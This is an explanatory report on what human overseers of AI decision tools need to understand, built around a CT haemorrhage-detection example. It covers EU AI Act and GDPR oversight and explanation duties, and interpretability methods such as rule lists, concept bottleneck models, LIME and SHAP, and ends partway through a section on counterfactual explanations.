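# What human overseers need from interpretability when AI systems make decisions in teams

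## What must a human overseer know about an AI decision-maker?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and air traffic services rely on it, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Overseers who can't tell what a system is doing will have trouble knowing when to step in. Interpretability researchers try to help people understand how AI models reach their outputs. Researchers disagree about how much of this understanding overseers need, and the answer depends a good deal on who is watching, how much time they have and what they can change.

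*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a hospital radiology department to illustrate a general framework for oversight, which twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy wrote after a seminar in 2025. In the example, an AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head for signs of a haemorrhage. If the tool detects one, it moves the scan up the worklist, highlights the suspect region and attaches a probability score. A radiologist reads the images, decides whether there is a bleed and signs the report. A senior radiologist later audits such decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance, and the developer can retrain or redesign the model.

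Human oversight, on one definition, is a "deliberate human activity" that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that someone assigned them this job, so a porter who happens to notice a wrong report is not overseeing the system. Oversight works to the extent that it makes harms rarer or milder, so a person who understands the tool perfectly but prevents no harm has failed at oversight.

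The framework has two layers. The task layer holds the job itself (finding an acute bleed), the AI tool, the doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT. The oversight layer holds the people who watch all that, with their software, their working time and their lines of communication. These are roles rather than individuals. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is in the task layer, and when she overrides a wrong flag she is doing oversight as well. Gaube and colleagues then split the oversight layer into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, which in the CT case look roughly like this:

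| Oversight | Who | What they watch | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologist | Flags, scores and heatmaps for one scan, next to the image and the patient's history | Continuously, while reading | Ignore or override the output, get a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety team, developer | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Retrain the model, redesign alerts, restrict or suspend use |
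| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audit findings, adverse events, departures from approved use | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

The people in this table need different kinds of knowledge. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) separated local interpretability (the reasons for one decision) from global interpretability (the patterns a model follows in general). They suggested that the time available and the user's expertise also affect what sort of explanation helps. The radiologist needs local interpretability. If the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another, each miss may look like ordinary bad luck to her, and only someone who can review months of cases can see the pattern.

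### Handover, error detection and synergy

Effective oversight can mean three things, which Gaube and colleagues rank by how much they demand.

Handover, in which the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, requires the overseer to know the least. In the CT case, the radiologist has to know that the tool has dropped out so that she can do what she would have done without it. Scans sometimes fail to reach the AI server, and on a busy worklist she could easily mistake an unprocessed scan for one with nothing wrong. She needs to know about the failure at once, before the order of the list determines what she reads first, but she doesn't need to know why it happened.

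An overseer who isn't already looking at the case needs more information. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe a remote overseer for a fleet of driverless cars in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar. The overseer does other work until a car requests help. Before taking over, the overseer needs to know the type of vehicle, its location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action. In this scenario the car makes the time-critical decisions, presumably because nobody can understand an unfamiliar traffic scene in a second or two.

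Error detection is harder because the tool doesn't signal when it has failed. It might give a high score to a calcification, which looks bright on CT much as fresh blood does, or miss a real bleed in a scan blurred by the patient's movement. The radiologist has to catch such errors before she signs the report. Gaube and colleagues treat her task as signal detection, in which she gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. A cue may be missing from her screen, or she may overlook or misread it. A probability score is easy to misread if it is badly calibrated, for instance if it shows 95% on calls that are right 70% of the time. So she needs to know about both the scan and the tool's typical errors, such as poor performance on patients who have had brain surgery.

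Synergy, also called complementarity, means that the human-AI team does better than either the human or the AI alone. It depends on appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A hypothetical example shows how hard this can be. Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool each judge whether 100 scans show a bleed. Alone, the tool gets 6 wrong and the radiologist gets 8 wrong, including 2 scans that both get wrong. They disagree on 10 scans, of which the tool gets 4 wrong and the radiologist gets 6 wrong. If she always accepts the tool's answer, the team makes 6 errors, the same as the tool alone. If she tosses a coin for each disagreement, the team makes about 7. To beat the tool, she has to resolve at least 7 of the 10 disagreements correctly, even though her own first reading was wrong on 6 of them.

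She needs a way to tell the 4 scans from the 6, and it has to work on each scan in the time it takes to read one. Knowing the tool's overall accuracy isn't enough, because that only supports deferring every time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes a related point about trust. Nothing is lost by giving control to a model that errs only where people also err, but if it errs on cases that people find easy, human supervision may always be worth keeping. The arithmetic makes it less surprising that human-AI teams often fall short of synergy in experiments.

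### Knowing and being able to act

All of this assumes that the overseer can act on what she knows. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom can take away. Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk.

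An overseer can have epistemic access without causal power. A senior radiologist may see from her audits that the tool misses bleeds on images from one new scanner, but she can't get the problem fixed if only the vendor can adjust the model and nobody with the authority to suspend it reads her audits. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. An overseer can also have causal power without epistemic access. A radiologist may have full authority to override every flag, but only ten seconds per scan and nothing on the screen except the flag. Because she can't tell which flags to override, her interventions may well add errors of their own.

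Power and knowledge also seem to affect each other, at least in how overseers feel about the job. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than overseers who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are self-reports, so they don't establish that powerless overseers know less. Still, an overseer who believes that nothing depends on her has little reason to look for the cue that matters. Time pressure can directly reduce both knowledge and power, because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning and, in extreme cases, too short to press the button.

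Self-control and fitting intentions have less to do with interpretability, but lacking either can undo its benefits. A radiologist who both uses and oversees the tool may have turnaround targets that discourage careful checking, which Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and adds principles from work psychology, based on the idea that people are more likely to want to do a job well if it is motivating.

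Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, a hospital that names a radiologist as overseer but gives her neither the time nor the information to do the job has not made her responsible for what goes wrong. She may be blamed anyway. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge vague because it varies with the setting. That is reasonable in a philosophical account, but it gives a hospital buying a CT tool no threshold to apply.

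### Adviser, partner and supervised agent

How much an overseer must know depends partly on what the AI does in the team. An AI adviser offers an opinion and a person decides. The CT tool mostly works this way, and its overseer has the big advantage of being able to look at the scan herself.

An AI can also be a partner with its own subtasks. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic control software that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and calculates flight paths that controllers no longer have to simulate in their heads. A controller builds on results that she did not produce and has little time to redo. She needs to know what went into them, because a proposed route may resolve one conflict but create another, or fail to account for something that only she knows. She also needs to know what triggered a collision alert, or she can't tell whether it is real.

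The third role is an agent that acts under supervision. Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes adjusts a patient's background insulin, often while the patient sleeps. The overseer is usually the patient, or a parent with no medical training. That person has to know where the glucose level is heading, how much insulin is still active in the body, whether the sensor reading is believable and how to suspend the pump. A finger-prick test or a shaky feeling can contradict the device, but automation can also make people less vigilant and mask symptoms they would otherwise notice.

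One product can have more than one role. The CT tool advises on whether a scan shows a bleed, but it reorders the worklist without anyone approving each change. If it misses a bleed, the delay can harm the patient before any radiologist opens the scan.

### Interpretability, explanation and faithfulness

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers constantly used the word "interpretability" without agreeing on what it meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed defining it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". For oversight, the most useful definition is close to theirs: the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. The word also refers to research that tries to increase that understanding. An explanation is any information offered to a person about why a model produced an output, such as a heatmap over a scan, a sentence of text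 or a list of similar past cases.

A faithful explanation identifies what actually drove the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. Lipton describes a model that learned to choose actions in a game and a second model that learned to put the strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. The second model's explanations could sound right but have little to do with how the first model chose its actions. In the CT case, suppose the tool outlines a bright patch and labels it as probable fresh blood, but its score rose because the image came from the emergency department's scanner. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it would reassure the radiologist without good reason.

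It is also hard to make an explanation both faithful and readable. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) contrasts descriptions simple enough for people to understand with complete ones, which let people anticipate a system's behaviour in more situations. The most accurate descriptions tend to be hard to read, and people often can't predict much from the most readable ones. A short explanation can be faithful but incomplete if it names one real cause and leaves out several others.

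### Does the overseer need an explanation at all?

In an older argument for interpretability, Lipton held that people ask for it when a model's formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, doesn't reflect the consequences of using the model. He cites a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. In the hospital data, patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk, and a test on the same kind of data would not have revealed the problem.

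Doshi-Velez and Kim tie the need for explanation to incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can measure uncertainty and reason about it with statistics. Incompleteness means that nobody has managed to write down everything that matters, such as every situation in which the CT tool might fail or every way it might be unfair. Explanations help make those gaps visible. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied and tested a system in real use so well that they trust it despite its flaws. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

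The reply to this argument is roughly that the second exception covers much of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it remains uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Trials justified both treatments. If a hospital insists on a model that people can follow, and that model is less accurate, doctors will miss some diagnoses. Critics have called the preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", a charge that *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out to answer. Even the pneumonia case can be read differently, because the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a question on which nobody had tested it.

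Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that an algorithm used to explain a model may be just as opaque as the model. If a second algorithm produces a heatmap to show how the CT model works, the radiologist gets an appealing picture but no particular reason to believe that it represents the model. Durán and Jongsma would rather ground trust in evidence of reliability from outside the algorithm, a position they call computational reliabilism. But they don't think that reliability settles what to do. A physician with good reason to believe a result still has to deliberate about whether acting on it is right for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of this compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with the same gap between justified belief and justified action.

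The heatmap argument seems to prove less than it first appears to, because people can test an explanation the way they test a model, by altering the feature it names and seeing whether the output changes. An explanation that passes enough of these tests deserves some trust, even if nobody can follow the algorithm behind it. It may not need to be exact either. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a black box and the accuracy of clinicians who use one.

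Tested reliability gives a hospital strong grounds for installing the tool. It is less useful to the radiologist with ten disagreements to settle, and the test results may no longer apply when the hospital changes its scanners or its patients change. Even so, she may not need to see inside the model. A well-calibrated confidence score might separate the good calls from the bad ones, and a rising rate of overrides might help the safety officer notice drift. Interpretability has to do better than these simpler signals or add something to them. The need for it also depends on the AI's role. Blackman, reviewing the arguments on both sides, found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but did not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. That fits the CT example, where the radiologist can check the advice against the image.

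### Four jobs for interpretability

People want interpretability for different purposes, and a method that serves one may be useless for another. One purpose is debugging, which is mostly the developer's job. The aim is to find out whether the model has learned the wrong thing, such as a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. The emergency scanner would be an example. A developer can spend days on this, using tools that a radiologist would not have time to use.

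Checking causes means establishing what drove a particular output. A senior radiologist investigating a missed bleed, for example, needs a faithful account of why the AI produced the output it did. A plausible but false account could be worse than none, because she would stop investigating.

Calibrating trust is the job closest to the radiologist's daily work. She should rely on the tool more where it performs well and less where it performs poorly. An explanation that makes her more confident in every output leads to overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong.

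Supporting intervention means helping someone choose whether to override one output, restrict the tool to certain patients, retrain it or suspend it. That person needs to know what each action would change. A safety officer who has traced a run of missed bleeds to a new scanner can have the tool switched off for that scanner alone. If she knows only that misses have gone up, she has to choose between suspending the tool everywhere and waiting for more cases.

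## What does the law require overseers to be able to understand?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its data-protection law sets a level of understanding that an overseer must reach, so a hospital buying the CT tool won't find there the threshold of "sufficient" knowledge that Sterz and colleagues left open. The EU has still tried harder than most jurisdictions. The AI Act has an article on human oversight, though its main duties on the subject don't apply yet, and the data-protection law gives people a right to learn how an automated decision about them was made.

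Most of those duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which include the medical device rules. Others are high-risk because they have uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Software that looks for brain haemorrhages would almost certainly qualify under the medical device rules. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, so having a radiologist sign every report doesn't change whether the tool is high-risk.

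### Four articles of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that makes a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that give the system's tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, "when appropriate", its performance on particular groups of people. The instructions must cover the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could read this as requiring it to describe any explanation feature the product has, but not to build one.

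Article 14 also binds providers, although it is about overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
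- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14's list covers what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power fairly well. The item on automation bias is weaker, because it requires only that an overseer be able to stay aware of the bias, and she can know all about it and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. Overseers must also only be "enabled" to understand the system, so a provider can make understanding possible without anyone checking that it happened. The Act's strictest oversight rule is for remote biometric identification. It generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, but it doesn't require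 them to understand more about the system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. The requirements for authority and support partly address the role conflicts and pseudo-options described earlier, since an overseer whom nobody listens to arguably lacks both.

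Article 86, as given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets a person affected by a decision demand an explanation from the deployer. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. A bank could probably say that a credit model's score was one of three factors it considered, and name the other two, without knowing how the model arrived at the score.

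### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not change the wording of the four articles.

| Rule | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Providers and deployers | In force since February 2025, loosened in July 2026 |
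| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of Annex III systems | In force since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect so far |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations that control personal data | In force since 2018 |

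The doubt about Article 86 arises because the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. Every Annex III system in use today predates December 2027, so on a literal reading, deployers of these systems do not yet have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though courts may read the rule differently.

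The same rule could exempt the CT tool for years. If the maker sells the first unit before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. How much retraining would count as a significant change is still unsettled. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

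One duty that already applies has become weaker. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, organisations only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This moves the law further from requiring proof of what an overseer understands.

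The amendments also let the Commission reduce the requirements of Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 26, for products whose own safety laws already protect people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify the cases, so medical devices could end up with lighter requirements.

There is little official guidance. The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that these guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. The organisations drafting the European standards have not finished, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development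 of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, suggests that they are not working very openly.

### The data-protection route

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and already enforceable. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but people usually still have a right to have a human step in and to contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, when such a decision has been made, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

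In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what "meaningful" means, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her an algorithm or a description of every step of the computation would not be enough, because she couldn't follow it. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' rights.

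The phrase "actually applied" is the closest these legal texts come to requiring a faithful explanation. If a customer's score really depended on her postcode, a company that offers a plausible story about her income hasn't told her which principles it applied. Someone can check an explanation based on changed data, as the Court suggests, by changing the data and running the model again. But such an explanation is only partial, because several different changes might each have reversed the refusal and the company can choose which one to mention.

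Article 86 of the AI Act may add little to the GDPR right to an explanation. According to an article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the newer right is secondary to the GDPR one and limited to certain high-risk systems. But it does cover decisions in which a human took part, which the GDPR right often doesn't. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the newer right, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the purpose of Article 86 is to let consumers challenge a decision effectively. BEUC is hardly neutral, but whether an explanation helps someone challenge a decision seems a better test than whether it is pleasant to read.

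A company can't always avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. In an earlier credit-scoring case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it.

### The supervisor's advice on oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, has a similar worry about people who rubber-stamp a system's output. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reviews common assumptions about oversight and argues that many are too optimistic. The paper does not interpret the law, but it is more concrete than the statutes.

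One of those assumptions is that a decision isn't automated if a human makes the final call. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating. The EDPS suggests that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is acting autonomously and organise oversight accordingly. Another assumption is that overseers have real authority. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

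The technical measures are mostly about detecting when the system may be unreliable. Systems should check whether the conditions for doing a task reliably are present, stop or change course if they aren't, and alert a person who can take over. The CT tool, for example, might decline to score a scan blurred by movement and mark it as unread in the worklist. That would help the radiologist more than most explanations would, without anyone needing to look inside the model. The measures also call for confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, presented through an interface that encourages the operator to think critically. The rationale is harder to get right. The EDPS wants operators to use it to judge whether the system's logic is sound, but if the rationale isn't faithful, they will be judging logic that the system didn't use.

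### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, so its rules on "high-impact" AI, including those for medical devices, are in force ahead of the EU's. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year on fines. Companies that supply such AI must have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. They must also arrange for people to manage and supervise the system.

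The Korean law lists what an explanation should contain, while Article 14 of the EU Act lists what an overseer should be able to do. The Korean approach is easier to check on paper. But it requires an explanation only as far as is technically feasible, so it might require the least explanation for the most opaque models. The EU's approach fits the purpose of oversight better, because an overseer could receive everything on the Korean list and still not know which flags to override.

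### The CT tool under these rules

Once Article 13 applies, the maker of the CT tool will have to document how accurate the tool is and what makes it less accurate. If the maker knows that it performs poorly on blurred scans or after brain surgery, the instructions must include this. The maker must also describe the tool's oversight measures, including any technical help for interpreting its output, so it would have to explain how to read a heatmap. The article doesn't expressly require the maker to test whether the heatmap shows what drove the score.

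The hospital has to choose competent overseers and give them training, authority and support. Ten seconds per scan would be hard to justify as "support". Someone also has to monitor the tool's performance over time and be able to suspend it, which the reporting radiologist can't do from her workstation. Until August 2028, the hospital will rely on medical device law, the softened AI literacy duty and its own judgment.

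Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the patient can request a copy of her personal data, which should include the tool's score if the hospital has kept it. Her claim to an explanation of the tool's logic is weak if a radiologist actually read the scan and made the decision. It would be stronger if the tool moved her scan down the worklist and she was harmed while waiting, because no human made that choice. Article 86 of the AI Act probably doesn't cover diagnosis. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and a tool that reorders scans from the emergency department does something similar, so a lawyer could at least try to argue that Article 86 applies.

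### Are open standards a strength or a loophole?

None of these texts specifies which method of explanation counts. A heatmap, a list of similar cases and a calibrated probability might all qualify as help with interpreting an output. The AI Act doesn't mention faithfulness. The phrase "correctly interpret" seems to imply it, but a radiologist can correctly read a heatmap as highlighting a bright patch even when the patch had nothing to do with the score. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseer has understood. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) addresses this problem. A checklist is cheap, but every item can be ticked while the overseer still doesn't understand the output. An experiment with real radiologists would be far more informative, but it takes time and money, and the result may not carry over to a hospital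 with other scanners and a busier night shift.

There are good reasons to leave the legal standard open. A parent supervising an insulin pump and a radiologist reading scans need different information, and Article 14 allows for this by tying oversight measures to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Methods also change faster than statutes, so a law requiring heatmaps would have been hard to undo if they turned out to mislead people. If Durán and Jongsma are right that evidence of reliability can justify trust in an opaque model, an open standard also lets a maker rely on good error data where no trustworthy explanation exists.

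Critics reply that organisations will do the minimum. A maker can add a heatmap, a hospital can show its staff a training video, and both can file the paperwork. The EDPS warns against oversight as a "symbolic gesture", and McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person in the loop needs a substantive role. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the burden should fall on the individual overseer. It favours a proposal for institutional oversight by Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate a system and then submit it to democratic review. Green's proposal was for governments, and democratic review of every radiology tool would be impractical, but requiring evidence before a tool is used would suit hospitals too.

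The case for leaving methods open is much stronger than the case for leaving results open. Lawmakers can't know which explanation will suit a radiologist in 2030, but they could ask a maker or hospital to show that radiologists using the tool catch a reasonable share of its errors. The Commission's forthcoming guidance and the European standards could include this request without any change to Article 14. It would also give the hospital a way, which the present texts don't provide, to find out before a patient is harmed that its overseers can't tell the tool's good calls from its bad ones.

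## How are explanations of AI decisions produced?

The law lets the maker of the CT tool choose how to explain its outputs. The maker can build a model simple enough for people to read, or build a complex one and explain its outputs afterwards. A complex model can be explained with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs, or white-box methods, which read or change its internals. These methods differ a lot in the time and resources they need and in what an overseer sees. Some suit a developer who can spend a week on them much better than a radiologist with a full worklist.

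### Models that people can read

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. A hypothetical list for ordering head scans might put a patient first if she takes blood thinners and has hit her head, then check whether she is losing consciousness, and otherwise leave the order alone. The developer supplies past cases, and an algorithm searches for a short list of rules that fits them. The overseer sees the entire model, so if a scan is placed last, she can point to the rule that put it there.

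An additive model handles gradual effects better. An algorithm learns a separate curve for each input, such as age or blood pressure, and the model adds up the curves' values for a patient to get a risk score. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs, to the pneumonia data that Lipton discusses. Its asthma term visibly lowered the predicted risk, so a doctor could spot the problem and have the term removed. A neural network could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

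Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a black box in every case, because one that did would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and an overseer doesn't know which kind she is looking at. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well.

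Rudin argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. Many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs as well. That rule is hard to object to, but it doesn't cover cases where the readable model performs worse.

Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of arrests. A head CT consists of several million brightness values, and nobody can write a short rule list about those. A readable CT tool would first have to turn them into features radiologists can name.

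To build a concept bottleneck model, people first choose a set of concepts. For a model that scores brain scans, these might include "dense region" and "midline shift" (pressure pushing the middle of the brain to one side). A neural network estimates each concept from the scan, and a simple final layer calculates the score from those estimates alone. If a radiologist sees that the model has wrongly reported a midline shift, she can correct it and watch the score change. Building such a model takes a lot of expert time, because someone has to choose the concepts and usually label thousands of scans with them.

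These models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something the task requires, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Newer versions recover accuracy by letting the network pass extra information to the final layer, but people can't read that information. Even without the extra information, the step from scan to concept is still a black box. That may matter less than it seems to, since the radiologist can check the image herself for a dense region.

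Developers can also simplify the network's structure without choosing concepts in advance, for instance by forcing most of its internal connections to zero. People then have fewer parts to trace and may find features that nobody thought to specify. Removing connections lowers accuracy, although Barez and colleagues suggest that making the model larger can restore it.

### Feature attribution

A maker that keeps a complex network often adds feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For images, these scores are usually shown as a heatmap. The method that needs the least computation is to calculate the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This takes about as long as running the model once more, but it requires access to the model's internals. The heatmap shows the radiologist which regions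 the output is sensitive to, but not what the network identified in them.

LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no access to the internals. It builds a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. For a CT scan, it works roughly like this:

1. Software divides the scan into regions and makes several hundred copies, each with a random selection of regions blanked out.
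2. The CT tool scores every copy.
3. The software fits a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. The radiologist sees the regions with the largest coefficients.

The linear model $g$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the tool's score for an altered copy $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight, which is larger when $z$ is close to the original scan $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises explanations that use too many regions. Someone has to choose the size of the regions, what to put in the blanks and how fast the weights fall off. Different choices, or a different random selection of copies, can produce different heatmaps for the same scan.

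Shapley values come from a problem in game theory, which is how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In an AI explanation, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates these values for machine-learning models. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

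$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a group of features that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The square brackets contain the change in output from adding $i$ to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose the CT tool gives a bleed a probability of 0.10 when a scan has neither a dense region nor a midline shift. It gives 0.50 with the dense region alone, 0.20 with the midline shift alone and 0.80 with both. With two findings, there are only two possible orders:

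| Order of adding the findings | Change from dense region | Change from midline shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dense region, then midline shift | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Midline shift, then dense region | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **0.50** | **0.20** |

The two scores add up to 0.70, the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Scores from this method always add up this way, which is a large part of its appeal. A radiologist could read these two as "the dense region added 50 points and the midline shift added 20".

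That reading leaves out the interaction between the findings. Separately, they raise the probability by 0.40 and 0.10, or 0.50 in total. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them. A radiologist who sees only the two scores can't tell that the tool gives extra weight to the combination, although that might be the most useful thing to know about it.

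Each additional finding doubles the number of model runs that the exact calculation requires. Two findings require four runs, but 20 would require 1,048,576. SHAP software therefore samples the combinations of findings or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

It is also unclear what it means for a finding to be absent. Software often fills the gap with values from other patients, which can create cases that rarely occur. For example, large bleeds tend to cause midline shift, so removing the dense region but keeping the shift produces an unusual scan, and the tool's score for it may be unreliable.

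Sawant and Krejčí's (2026) review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, points out that strongly correlated inputs can mislead both LIME and SHAP, and that classifiers with similar accuracy can rank features very differently on the same data. The different rankings aren't necessarily a fault in the method, because two models may really rely on different inputs. But each ranking describes only one model and shouldn't be read as a medical fact about bleeds. A safety officer could average the size of each input's scores over several months of scans to see which inputs the tool relies on most overall.

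### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. Given the original case $x$, the software searches for a changed case $x'$ that minimises the distance $d(x,x')$ while producing the other decision. The EU Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit checks.

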